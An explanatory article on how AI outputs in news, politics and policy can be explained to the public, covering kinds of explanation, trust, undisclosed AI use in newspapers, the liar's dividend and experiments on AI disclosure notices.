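# Explaining AI outputs to the public in news, politics and public policy

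## What does it mean to explain an AI output to the public?

An AI output is any text, image, audio, video, summary, answer or score that an AI system produced, wholly or partly. News organisations, political campaigns, chatbot companies and governments publish such outputs, and some of these outputs shape what people know and believe about public affairs. Explaining an output to the public means giving readers, voters and citizens enough information to understand, check and challenge it. The subject draws on explainable AI, a field of computer science that studies how to make a system's decisions understandable. It also draws on older work in philosophy and psychology on what an explanation is and when people should trust what others tell them.

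More people are getting news from AI chatbots. For its 2026 *Digital News Report*, the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism surveyed almost 100,000 people online in 48 markets. The University of Oxford announced that weekly use of AI chatbots for news had risen from 7% to 10%, while trust in news had dropped to 37%, the lowest since the institute began measuring it in 2015. Trust fell in 29 of the 48 markets. Because the survey was online, the 10% figure is probably too high for countries where many people are offline. The survey also doesn't show that chatbots caused the fall in trust.

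### Four things that go by the name of explanation

In a hypothetical example, a city is about to vote on a congestion charge, a daily fee for driving into the centre. A resident asks an AI assistant whether the charge would cut traffic, and the assistant says yes, probably by about 15% inside the zone. The resident wants an explanation, which could mean at least four things.

An explanation can tell the public where an answer came from, for example that a language model wrote it after searching the web and that no person read it before it appeared on the screen. An AI notice is a visible statement telling the audience that someone used AI, and it can be anything from a one-word label to a detailed account.

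The resident may instead want a justification, meaning evidence or an argument that the answer is correct, regardless of what made the system produce it. Here that would include traffic counts from before and after other cities introduced a charge, this city's own forecast, and some reason to think this city resembles the others, such as a similar fee or bus network.

A causal explanation is an account of what in the input, instructions or training led the system to this output rather than another. The 15% may have come from a page by the city's transport department because the search returned that page first. The company's system prompt, the standing instructions it gives its chatbot before the user writes anything, may favour a plain yes or no. The resident's own wording may also have led the chatbot to give one answer rather than another.

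An explanation can also cover who is responsible for the claim and how the resident can object to it. The responsible party might be the company behind the assistant or a local newspaper that has put the assistant on its website. In either case, the resident needs a named party, a way to complain and someone with the power to correct the answer. Full accountability also requires someone to explain their conduct to others who can question it, judge it and impose consequences.

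Each of these can be given without the others. A label reading "AI-generated" under the answer gives only its origin. A campaign volunteer could paste the answer into an unsigned leaflet with six good references and no mention of AI. Readers could then check the claim without knowing what wrote it or whom to contact about a mistake. An engineer at the company could rerun the question without the transport department's page and see the answer change to "the evidence is mixed". This would establish a cause and teach the engineer a good deal about the assistant, but nothing about traffic. A newspaper could print the 15% figure under an editor's name, with a corrections desk to handle mistakes, without giving any evidence for the figure or saying how it was produced.

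People most easily confuse justification with causal explanation, because both answer the question "why?". In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of social science research on explanation, Miller (2017) follows Biran and Cotton in distinguishing the two. A justification shows why a decision is good, without necessarily describing how the system reached it. The traffic counts might strongly support the 15% even if the assistant would have said "yes" to any transport policy. An explanation is faithful if it reports the factors that produced the output, and plausible if it sounds convincing, whether or not it is faithful. A chatbot asked "why did you say that?" will usually give a plausible list of reasons, but only measurement can show how faithful such lists are.

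Even the causal question is ambiguous. Miller cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who separates "how come?" from "what for?". Planets are round because of physics, not for any purpose, while ball bearings are round because a designer wanted them to roll. If someone asks why the assistant opened with a confident yes, the "how come?" answer involves search results and training. The "what for?" answer, if there is one, concerns what the company wanted from its product, and people may care about that more in political matters.

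Miller defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question that cites causes. Under this definition, information about an AI output's origin and who is responsible for it is not an explanation, but the public still needs it. Much of the technical literature covers only the causal part of what a voter would ask for.

### What people want when they ask why

The most consequential finding in Miller's survey of more than 250 publications is that people ask contrastive questions. When they ask why something happened, they mostly want to know why it happened rather than something else, usually the thing they expected. Philosophers call what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. An answer can explain the fact relative to one foil but not another. In Miller's example, a woman opens a door because she is hot. This explains why she did not leave the door shut, but not why she opened it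 instead of turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either.

Readers of the congestion answer will have different foils in mind, so no single paragraph under the answer would serve them all. An opponent of the charge wonders why the assistant said "traffic will fall" rather than "traffic will move to the ring road", and the explanation may lie in the pages that the search returned. A neighbour who asked the same question and got a vaguer answer wonders why the two answers differ, which may be because of how each of them worded the question. A reporter who asked last month wonders why the figure was 8% then, and the explanation may be that the model has since been updated.

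Contrastive questions are easier to answer in one respect, because the explainer only has to find what differs between the fact and the foil and can ignore the other causes, or not even know them. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) describes contrastive explanations as worth pursuing partly because they are simpler to generate than an account of how a whole model works. But the explainer has to know the foil, and a newspaper that prints one explanation for all its readers cannot ask each of them. Using "why this answer rather than not this answer?" does not help because, as Miller notes, following Lipton, that question takes a full list of causes to answer. A publisher can guess the likeliest foils or let readers ask their own questions.

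Some philosophers doubt that all explanation works by contrast. *Explaining Explanations in AI* reports Ruben's objection that traditional theories can handle the contrastive cases well enough. Van Bouwel and Weber hold that some why-questions have no hidden foil and come from plain curiosity about how a fact fits into the world. But they accept that people typically turn to contrast when something unexpected happens, and a driver who opposes the charge would probably find a confident "yes, it would work" unexpected.

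People also expect an explanation to be selective. They choose one or two causes from a sometimes infinite number as the explanation, and Miller warns that cognitive biases influence the choice. He argues that for most AI models, showing a layperson the whole causal chain is not an explanation. So if the company published the assistant's full log, with every search query, every retrieved page and the system prompt, it would provide the material for an explanation, but someone else would still have to write it.

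Whoever selects what goes into an explanation has an opportunity to persuade. Miller notes that the explainer may want to create trust while the listener wants to understand, and a less likely but more convincing explanation may then serve the explainer better. He allows that this might even be desirable where it leads people to act in some positive way. Such persuasion is tolerable in a fitness app, but it would be hard to tell from manipulation when the explainer is a company, a campaign or a city government with a stake in the vote.

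According to the same survey, people find statistical explanations less satisfying than causal ones. Residents will probably find "a fee pushes some drivers onto the bus" a better explanation than "traffic fell in most cities that tried it". For someone deciding how to vote, though, the record of other cities may well be the stronger evidence. The more satisfying explanation can be the less informative one, which is one reason to be wary of judging public explanations by how much people like them.

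### Well-placed trust

Miller also describes explanation as a conversation, in which the explainer fits the account to what the listener already believes and the listener can ask further questions. Publication leaves little room for this exchange. The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, a set of excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, recalls that Socrates published nothing because he did not want his words to reach people who could not question him. Broadcasting and the press have the same problem on a larger scale. A chatbot allows some of this exchange, since the resident can ask it to say more. But the resident still cannot question the people who wrote the forecast behind the 15%, or those who wrote the system prompt.

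O'Neill argues that we need trust only where we lack proof, and that we will then sometimes trust the wrong people. More trust is therefore not worth wanting for its own sake. In her TEDx talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she calls seeking it a "stupid aim" and points to the investors who gave Bernard Madoff their savings and, if anything, trusted too much. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a Gresham College lecture, she adds that misplaced trust is valuable mainly to people who make a business of deceiving others. She thinks the sensible aim is to trust the trustworthy and not the untrustworthy.

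O'Neill says that to place trust well, we have to judge whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in a particular matter. She would trust a certain schoolteacher to teach the reception class to read, but not to drive the school minibus. Similarly, a resident might reasonably rely on the assistant to summarise the city's consultation paper, but not to forecast traffic. People who want to be trusted must give usable evidence that they deserve it, and some of the best evidence comes from making themselves vulnerable. Her example is a shop that takes back socks without asking questions. A publisher gives similar evidence when it promises to correct its AI answers prominently and then does so.

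Disclosure helps when people can trace a specific claim to a particular source and run some checks on it. More disclosure does not automatically help. O'Neill holds that deception damages trust but secrecy often does not, and that a flood of unsorted information may only confuse people. In a later book on digital communication, O'Neill discusses anonymity, which makes it harder for readers to tell reliable claims from unreliable ones. A leaflet that hides both its author and its use of AI makes that judgment harder in two ways.

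In *Making Algorithms Trustworthy*, a talk to machine-learning researchers, Spiegelhalter (2018) applied the argument to algorithms, saying that organisations should not aim to increase trust in them. The corresponding goal for AI answers is appropriate reliance, which means accepting an answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting a wrong answer is overreliance. By this standard, an explanation does harm if it makes residents believe the 15% figure more firmly whether or not the figure is sound. An AI notice that makes them believe the figure less may do harm or good, depending on whether the figure is sound.

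The same reasoning applies to the 37% who trust the news. O'Neill distrusts such numbers because pollsters ask about trust in general, while in practice people distinguish between journalists and between tasks. She also points out that people keep using services they say they distrust. Polls do show a real fall in the trust people report. Whether people are wrong to answer that way depends on how trustworthy the news they see has become, which no opinion poll can measure.

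Checking takes time and skill, and O'Neill grants that active checking is hard for many of us. The Royal Society's *Science as an open enterprise* (2012), from a working group that included O'Neill, describes the same problem in science. The principle is to take nobody's word for it, but most citizens can judge only the practices and standards of scientists, not the evidence itself. Both propose intermediaries as part of the solution. O'Neill wants institutions to account for themselves to people with enough time and experience to assess what they hear, and the Royal Society wants open argument among experts who also take part in public debate.

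The Royal Society also set a test for what it called intelligent openness. Data must be accessible, so that people can readily find them, and intelligible to those who wish to scrutinise them. They must also be usable by others and assessable, so that people can judge how reliable the data are and how competent their makers were. A member of the working group wrote in *An intelligently open enterprise* (2012) that mass disclosure usually fails this test, and that preparing research data properly costs between 1 and 10% of research funding. Preparing data for non-specialists takes far more effort.

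The Royal Society meant its test for research data, but it applies fairly easily to the congestion answer. The forecast behind the 15% is accessible if a link to it appears beside the answer, but hardly accessible if a reader must search for it in a help centre. It is intelligible if the resident can tell what "traffic" means (vehicles entering the zone, say, or total miles driven). To assess it, the resident needs to know who paid for it and how accurate the forecaster's earlier predictions were. It is usable if the resident can, for example, quote it at a public meeting or send in a correction.

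Assessing the assistant is separate from assessing its forecast. Spiegelhalter's *Should We Trust Algorithms?* distinguishes claims made by an algorithm from claims made about it. The 15% is a claim by the assistant, whereas if the company advertises that its assistant is right nine times in ten, that is a claim about the assistant. A resident who cannot judge traffic models might still rely on such a record if someone independent tested the assistant on questions like this one.

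### Why a public claim is harder to explain than a loan refusal

Much of the demand for explainable AI arose from decisions about individuals. *Interpretable machine learning* (2020), a UK policy briefing, cites a recommendation against using any AI system that could have a substantial impact on an individual's life unless it can explain its decisions. When a bank refuses a loan, one person is affected and knows it. The obvious question is why the bank refused the loan instead of approving it, and the applicant can use the explanation to challenge the decision. A patient whose scan an AI system has flagged is in a similar position.

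The congestion answer has no such person. Thousands of residents may receive it, but none of them is its subject. Each may see it in a private chat and in slightly different words, so there may be no common text for anyone to inspect. Taken literally, the recommendation would not cover this answer, because the answer has no substantial impact on any one resident's life, although many such answers together might swing the vote.

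Harm is also hard to trace. Suppose the charge passes and traffic falls by 3%. Fuel prices, the weather and a new tram line will all have had some effect, and a resident who voted yes might have done so without the assistant. Nobody here has a personal reason to look for the mistake, as a refused borrower does, so a wrong figure can go uncorrected for a long time.

This limits a remedy that works fairly well for individuals. Walmsley, in *AI and the Value of Transparency*, argues that where we cannot fully understand an AI system, being able to challenge its decisions may still secure justice, fairness or impartiality. In effect, responsibility partly substitutes for causal explanation. But someone has to make the challenge, and *Transparent to whom* (2018) argues more generally that nobody can hold algorithms accountable without a critical audience. For public claims, that audience would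 have to consist largely of journalists, researchers and rival campaigns, who need more than a resident does. To find out whether the assistant leans towards one side, they would want the retrieved pages, the system prompt, the model version and a way to ask the same question a few hundred times.

Finally, the people who receive the answer disagree about what matters. A doctor and a patient both want the patient to get well, but the city's residents share no such aim. The assistant's "yes" was about traffic, and a reader could easily take it as an endorsement of the charge. Yet a cleaner who drives in before dawn, a shopkeeper and the parent of a child with asthma might each care most about a different question. Evidence can show roughly how far traffic would fall, but not how much that fall is worth to the people who pay for it. A justification that treats these as the same question will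 mislead even if all its figures are right.

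## What happens when AI use is hidden or cannot be explained?

Journalists, researchers and rival campaigns can challenge an AI output only if they know that AI helped produce it. In American newspapers, they usually have no way to tell. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers put online between June and September 2025 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and another 3.9% as mixed, meaning that some passages looked human and others did not.

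### How much AI text goes unannounced

The reliability of the 9% figure depends on how often Pangram mistakenly flags human writing. The company puts that rate at 0.001% for news text, and an outside test that Russell and colleagues cite found 0.08%. They also ran Pangram on 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, when almost nobody had access to ChatGPT, and it flagged five, or 0.1%. Even at that rate, false alarms would account for fewer than 200 of the 17,059 flagged news articles. The makers of Pangram are among the co-authors, which is a reason for some caution, but a rival detector, GPTZero, agreed with Pangram on 88% of a test set of 1,000 articles.

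Russell and colleagues read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven told readers about the AI use. Given the sample size, the true share is probably between 2% and 7%. The researchers found no public AI policy at 186 of the 200 newspapers, and two of the other 14 had banned AI-written content altogether.

The AI detector Pangram flagged 9.3% of articles at papers with a circulation under 100,000, compared with 1.7% at larger ones. At the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, it flagged about 4.5% of opinion pieces and 0.7% of news articles. Many of the flagged opinion pieces were by guests, including senators, governors and chief executives, so readers may have taken a model's phrasing for the guest's own.

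A detector's flag doesn't show what the AI did. An article flagged as mixed might be a reporter's draft with a few sentences polished by AI, or a chatbot's draft with a few sentences written by a person. Some reporters may not know that their article contains AI text. In one California newspaper, the detector rated an article as human-written but flagged a quotation in it as AI-generated, probably because the person quoted had used a chatbot to write it. Undisclosed AI use therefore includes cases where people did not know there was anything to disclose, as well as cases where they hid it.

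Undisclosed AI text also seems to contain more mistakes. The researchers checked 100 articles that Pangram classified as AI-generated and 100 that it classified as human-written, and found at least one made-up claim in 41 of the first group and 5 of the second. Typical errors were fabricated quotes and wrong statistics. The samples are small, and newspapers that rely on AI may also have fewer editors, so AI may not explain the whole difference. Whatever the cause, readers who don't know whether an article is AI-generated can't adjust for the difference.

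### Where accountability breaks

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, treats accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, meaning a specific person or body such as a parliament, a court or a journalist. The actor explains, the forum questions and judges, and the actor may face consequences. These can be as informal as bad publicity, but Bovens thinks they have to be possible, because otherwise the actor is only giving information. For a similar reason, he does not count transparency alone as accountability.

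Bovens wrote about European officials, but the steps also apply fairly well to newspapers and consultancies, which answer to less formal forums, mainly readers and clients. Hidden AI use can undermine any of these steps.

Hidden AI use can prevent even the first step, because a forum that doesn't suspect AI has no reason to ask about it. Readers of the unsigned leaflet on the congestion charge might dispute the 15%, but they would be unlikely to ask what the volunteer had typed into a chatbot. If someone does ask, there may be nobody who can explain. The editor may not know that a freelancer used a chatbot, and the freelancer may not have kept the conversation. Neither can say why the model produced that sentence rather than another. Questioning can then go no further, because the person who signed the piece can only reply that the tool supplied the sentence.

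People can still identify some errors without knowing how they were made. Anyone with a library catalogue, for example, can establish that a book does not exist. It is much harder to judge the conduct behind the error, because the same false sentence could come from a writer who never checked it or from one whose employer left no time for checking. When responsibility is unclear in this way, the consequences tend to fall on whoever is easiest to identify.

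### Who noticed and who paid

In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list with 15 titles, ten of which did not exist. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* printed the same list. The authors were real, so the list looked plausible at a glance. It credited Isabel Allende, for example, with a novel called *Tidewater Dreams* that she never wrote. Readers noticed and posted pictures of the page. The story was fairly easy to reconstruct because the freelancer who compiled the list admitted that he had used AI and had not checked the results. King Features, the syndicate that supplied the supplement containing the list, stopped working with him. The *Sun-Times*, whose newsroom had not produced the supplement, did not charge subscribers for that edition.

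A more expensive case came to light in Australia a few months later. The consulting firm Deloitte had charged the government about A$440,000 for a review of the computer system that helps penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited academic works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed for the first time that the firm had used a GPT-4o model, and refunded the last instalment of its fee. The government probably got some money back because it had a contract with the firm. But when a firm discloses only that it used a model, readers still cannot tell which passages to distrust.

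*AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) is a running list of AI-related failures kept for the trade publication *Press Gazette*. In one case, the *New York Times* presented an AI summary of the views of Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian opposition leader, as a direct quotation. The mistake harmed Poilievre because readers had no reason to doubt that the quoted words were his. In another, the non-profit *Mississippi Free Press* ran an AI-written column by an author who did not exist, and became suspicious only when the author sent an invoice in a different name. *Wired* caught a supposed freelancer called Margaux Blanchard the same way in 2025. An invoice can expose a false name, but it doesn't show who instructed the AI or why.

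Sometimes a real journalist discovers their own name on an article made with AI. *Journalist Accuses Ohio's Main Newspaper* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports a journalist's complaint that Cleveland.com put her byline on an article from its AI "Express Desk" while she was on her honeymoon, without her knowledge or consent. If she is right, a reader with a question about the article would have put it to someone who had no part in writing it. *Journalist fired by Clickout Media saw robot reporter take over their byline* (Waugh, 2026) describes a similar case, in which an AI "ghost" reporter took over the byline of a journalist the company had fired.

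Publishers often respond to improper AI use by removing the articles. The *Washington Sun* removed some articles that had improperly used AI and updated others, according to Editor and Publisher's *Washington Sun removes, updates articles that improperly used AI*, and in at least one case an editor's note replaced the whole article. Removing an article stops an error from spreading, but it leaves outsiders with less to examine than a visible correction would.

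People could establish all of these errors without knowing how a language model picks its words. Once they started asking, they could also find out some of what the humans involved had done, such as who used the tool and who failed to check, and that was enough to assign some blame. This works for invented books and false names. It would work much less well for a summary of a policy debate in which every fact is correct but the strongest argument on one side is missing, because the complaint would be about why the model left something out. Such cases are also much less likely to reach a list of scandals, so the known incidents are probably not representative of what goes wrong.

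### Why people keep quiet

Disclosing AI use can also reduce trust. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors, to compare trust in people who disclosed AI use with trust in those who did not. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that disclosure lowered trust in every experiment. Trust fell by 16% when students learned that a professor had used AI for grading, 18% when investors saw that a firm's advertisements disclosed AI use, and 20% when clients learned that a graphic designer had used it. In the grading experiment, students also trusted the teacher who used AI less than one who had given the grading to a teaching assistant (Glessmer, 2025), so they were not simply objecting to delegation.

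Trust still fell when people softened the disclosure by saying that AI had only proofread their work or that a human had reviewed the result. In EGADE's *I Use AI at Work*, Schilke and Reimann add that trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. The drop was smaller among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate, but not among frequent users of AI.

The most likely reason is that people expect human effort. In a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann (2026) analysed written interviews and then ran another experiment with short scenarios. Their results fit a chain in which disclosure makes the work seem less typical of how people do the job, which makes the worker seem less committed and then less authentic, and this lowers trust. Readers of political news may care about typicality, commitment and authenticity, but all three are separate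 from whether the article is accurate.

Disclosing AI use lowers trust, but Schilke told Ober that trust "drops even further" when a third party reveals it, for example after running a detector. Reimann and Schilke therefore conclude in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025) that being upfront may be the better policy.

Whether hiding AI use preserves more trust than admitting it depends on the chance of exposure. Suppose admission reduces trust by *d*, exposure reduces it by a larger amount *e*, and the probability of exposure is *p*. Hiding then reduces trust by *p* × *e* on average, so someone who cares only about trust does better by hiding whenever *p* is smaller than *d*/*e*. If exposure does twice as much damage as admission, hiding is better as long as the chance of exposure is below one half. The chance for a typical article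 is probably far lower, since only 7 of 200 flagged newspaper articles carried notices and few readers are likely to run a detector.

Some people feel pressure to hide their AI use. In interviews for *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026), researchers often saw disclosure in academic papers as an "honour" system, because nobody verifies the statements. Several preferred to describe their AI use vaguely because they worried about how readers would react. A respondent in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) would "probably be ashamed to admit using the tools". A rule that requires disclosure but is never checked would mostly penalise the people who obey it. Schilke and Reimann suggest enforcing mandatory policies with detectors, which would make hidden use more likely to be caught but would sometimes wrongly flag honest writers.

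Most of these experiments concern workplaces, and results for news may differ. *Perceptions of AI-generated news* (2025) reports preliminary results from an experiment with 997 people. Bylines that mentioned AI from the start had no significant effect on credibility, but revealing concealed AI use afterwards reduced the credibility of both the article and its source. The Arizona experiments also found that being exposed was worse than disclosing AI use, but the penalty for disclosure was much larger there. The samples also come from few countries. The disclosure experiments reviewed in *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (2026), a comparison of Denmark and Romania, all used American, Dutch or British participants.

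By O'Neill's standard, trust kept by not mentioning AI is not obviously worth having. The students who heard nothing about AI trusted their professor more because they were missing a fact. Whether the other students' lower trust was better placed depends on how well the AI graded, which the trust scores don't measure.

### The liar's dividend

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a genuine recording can claim it is fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend. Their argument, summarised in the Brennan Center's *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar's Dividend*, implies that teaching the public about deepfakes also makes false denials more believable. Each exposed case of hidden AI text or images may have the same effect, although the experiments so far have not tested this.

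Someone can gain from the liar's dividend even if few people believe the lie. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) gives the example of a military commander before the International Criminal Court who is confronted with a video of an unlawful order and says that someone cloned the audio. The claim can help the commander procedurally even if it doesn't persuade the judges, presumably because the other side must spend time and money proving that the recording is real.

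*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models the liar's dividend by setting the credibility of a denial equal to the share of recordings people believe are fake. Suppose there are 1,000 damaging recordings of politicians, 900 genuine and 100 fake. A voter who knows only this should give a denial a 10% chance of being true. Now suppose that cameras attach a digital signature that forgers cannot copy, and that 80% of the genuine recordings carry one. Nobody can plausibly deny those 720. The unsigned recordings now consist of 180 genuine ones and 100 fakes, so a denial of an unsigned recording has a 36% chance of being true. Signing protects most genuine recordings but makes the rest easier to dismiss, including those a bystander films on an old phone that cannot sign them.

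*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports the largest experimental test, which surveyed 15,287 American adults in five experiments in 2021 and 2022. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four politicians, all by then out of office, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In most of the experiments, the politician then either gave no response or falsely claimed that the story was fake. In one version of the claim, the politician stressed how hard it has become to know what is true, and in another, the politician blamed political opponents.

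Both versions of the false claim worked against written reports, raising support for the politician by 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations in the two experiments that used both text and video. In the first of these, the share of people who said they would not support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. The false claims mostly failed against video, although the version that blamed opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022. Falsely claiming that a report was fake also worked better than apologising, and general trust in the media did not fall. In another experiment, fact-checking eliminated the gain in support.

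These results are better evidence for the liar's dividend in general than for one that comes from AI. A politician can easily dismiss a written report of a scandal as fake news without mentioning AI. Claiming misinformation also worked at least as well as a plain denial, but not clearly better, and plain denials have always helped some politicians. The effect was weak for video, which is the most direct test of deepfakes.

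Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found a much larger effect. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a genuine video of one of two American state politicians slurring through a speech. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either falsely called the video a deepfake or apologised. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 when they lied, and 2.97 and 3.01 when they apologised. Participants who read the lie were also more inclined to think the video was manipulated.

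The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. Schiff and colleagues compared the deepfake claim with silence, whereas Grohmann and colleagues compared it with an apology, which amounted to admitting to being drunk at work. Part of the gap between liars and apologisers must therefore come from the harm of confessing. Grohmann and colleagues' own analysis supports this, since only about a sixth of the effect ran through the belief that the video was fake. Without a group that saw no response, nobody can tell how much the lie itself helped. The newest of these data are from early 2024, and fake video has become much better since, so the present size of the liar's dividend is unknown.

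### Is an outlet's record enough?

There is a reasonable argument that readers don't need to know which tools an outlet uses. Newspapers don't disclose their use of spellcheckers. Readers judge a newspaper by whether its past stories proved accurate and whether it corrects those that didn't, which is close to what O'Neill recommends. On this view, disclosing AI use mostly hurts careful publishers, who lose trust over a tool that made no difference to the facts. Tobitt recounts that the Australian site Crikey took down a series of articles because the writer had used ChatGPT during editing, against the site's policy. If the articles were accurate, it is hard to say how this use of ChatGPT harmed readers.

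In a survey by Trusting News, whose research appears in *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences*, 94% of respondents wanted journalists to be open about AI use. But people may want a notice about AI use without needing one. In later research, 42% trusted a story less after seeing such a notice, according to WYSO's *People want journalists to say when they use AI* (2026).

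A better objection is that a track record is evidence about the people and routines that produced it, and hidden AI use can replace both while the name stays the same. In October 2026, *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* (Waugh, 2026) reported that one writer, who appeared to be using AI heavily, was producing most of the business news site Quartz, at more than 50 stories a day. Over a ten-hour day, that leaves at most 12 minutes per story, including any checking. Readers who trust Quartz because of what its reporters did years ago are relying on a record that is weak evidence about the site today.

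Track records are also thinnest where readers would most need to rely on them. Pangram flagged AI text most often in small local papers, whose mistakes few outsiders look for, and among guest opinion writers, who may have no record as journalists. An error enters an outlet's record only after someone finds it. Deloitte had a well-established reputation, and its invented references came to light because one academic happened to know the literature.

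Readers can rely on an outlet's record if the same named people still check every line, whatever software they used. That record is no longer enough when AI has changed who does the checking, or whether anyone does, because readers cannot see the change from the outside. A notice saying "No editor read this before publication" would help them more than the name of the model. The publisher need not release the prompts and drafts, as long as it keeps them and a client, regulator or court can demand to see them.

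## What do readers learn from a notice that AI was used?

A notice such as "No editor read this before publication" can help only readers who see and understand it. Most experiments on AI notices in news have instead measured whether the notice lowers people's trust in the article or the outlet. This drop, called the trust penalty, appears in some experiments but not in others, and results are mixed on whether a longer notice makes it worse.

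### One line or a full paragraph

*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) compared articles with no AI notice, a one-line notice and a detailed notice. The researchers recruited 40 people from around a campus and analysed the results from 34. The other six said in interviews that they had missed or not read the notice in at least one session. The researchers put the notices at the top of the articles and told participants to read the notices first, so ordinary readers probably miss them far more often.

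Each participant read 12 short articles, half about politics and half about lifestyle, over three sessions. For each article, ChatGPT had either lightly edited a published news article or written a new one from it. The articles in the first session had no notices. In the other two sessions, 16 people saw a one-line notice, such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool", and 18 saw a detailed one. The detailed notices listed what the AI had done, stated that a human had reviewed the text, mentioned the outlet's principles and gave an address for reporting errors.

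Participants rated each article for fairness, lack of bias and accuracy, which gave a trust score out of 15. They could also spend a token to see the outlet and headline of the source article. At the end of each session, they said whether they would subscribe.

| | No notice | One-line notice | Detailed notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political articles | 10.57 | 10.70 | 10.69 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles | 9.94 | 10.16 | 9.18 |
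| Source checks per article | 0.309 | 0.415 | 0.459 |
| Would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The detailed notice significantly lowered trust only in lifestyle articles. Trust in political articles hardly changed. The share of readers who would subscribe fell from 50% to 28%, but with so few people the drop narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). It was significant only in the sessions where ChatGPT had written most of the text. In those sessions, 22% of readers who saw detailed notices would subscribe.

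Source-checking rose most clearly for political articles, where readers made 0.37 checks per article without a notice and 0.54 with a detailed one. Prajod and colleagues had planned to treat checking as a sign of distrust, but 22 participants said they checked a source out of interest in the topic, while 19 mentioned trust. For news about public affairs, it would be a fairly good result if a notice led people to check the source without lowering their trust.

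The session without notices always came first, so any comparison with it mixes the effect of the notice with practice, boredom and growing suspicion about the experiment's purpose. Comparing the one-line notice with the detailed one avoids this problem, because participants were randomly assigned to one or the other. In that comparison too, the detailed notice did significantly worse for lifestyle articles. But each group had fewer than 20 people, all of whom had used AI tools before.

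In the position paper *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?*, Prajod (2026) writes that detailed notices in this experiment reduced trust, but doesn't mention that trust scores fell significantly only for lifestyle articles. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper about labels on social media, summarises what appears to be the same experiment and also omits this limit. An editor who read only these summaries might cut the notices on election coverage to one line because of how 18 people reacted to lifestyle articles.

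### What larger studies found

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) used a much better sample: 3,861 British adults from a panel recruited from randomly selected addresses. In mid-2024 they read an article, laid out like a BBC News page, about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Half of them saw a version that ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".

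The notice lowered readers' ratings of the article's accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and their interest in the policy by 0.096 points on a four-point scale. It had no significant effect on their support for the policy or their concern about misinformation in general. Such a notice may therefore make voters believe an article slightly less without changing their opinion of the policy, at least after they read one article on a subject where many people already lean one way.

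Half of the participants had first read a few sentences explaining what generative AI is and that news media had started using it. Wang and colleagues expected this explanation to increase the penalty, but it reduced it. Their estimates imply a penalty of about 0.24 points without the explanation and 0.08 with it.

In *Or they could just not use it?*, Toff and Simon showed 1,483 people in the United States one of three AI-written articles, about the film *Barbie*, a summit of the BRICS countries or the investigation of Hunter Biden. On a scale from 0 to 10, people who saw an AI notice rated the news organisation's trustworthiness at 5.5 on average, compared with 5.9 among people who saw no notice. The two groups rated the article's accuracy and fairness about the same. Readers seem to have marked down the organisation for using AI rather than for any fault they found in the text.

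In trials run by Trusting News, ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland put notices of AI use on real stories and invited readers to answer a survey. Of those who responded, 42% said the notice made them less likely to trust the story, and 30% said it made them more likely to. People with strong views about AI were probably the most likely to respond, so two experiments with broader American samples are better evidence of how the public reacts.

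The first experiment, with 3,995 people, used made-up stories from a made-up outlet. Notices about using AI to transcribe interviews or analyse documents lowered trust in the outlet slightly but significantly. Notices about AI drafting also lowered trust, but not significantly. Drafting did not clearly reduce trust more than transcription did, although it hands over far more of a reporter's work to AI. The second experiment, with 2,008 people, used real stories from Swiss Info and *USA Today*. A notice about AI summaries had no significant effect on trust, and a notice about AI translation had almost no effect.

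The Trusting News experiment also varied how much detail the notice gave. Some people learned only that the newsroom had used AI, while others also read how and why it had done so and whether a human had reviewed the result. Confidence in the outlet rose as the notice became longer, the reverse of what Prajod and colleagues found for lifestyle articles. The Trusting News result deserves more weight because the experiment had about a hundred times as many people and showed each version to a separate group. But even the longest notice did not fully restore confidence, which was highest among people who saw no notice or were told that nobody had used AI.

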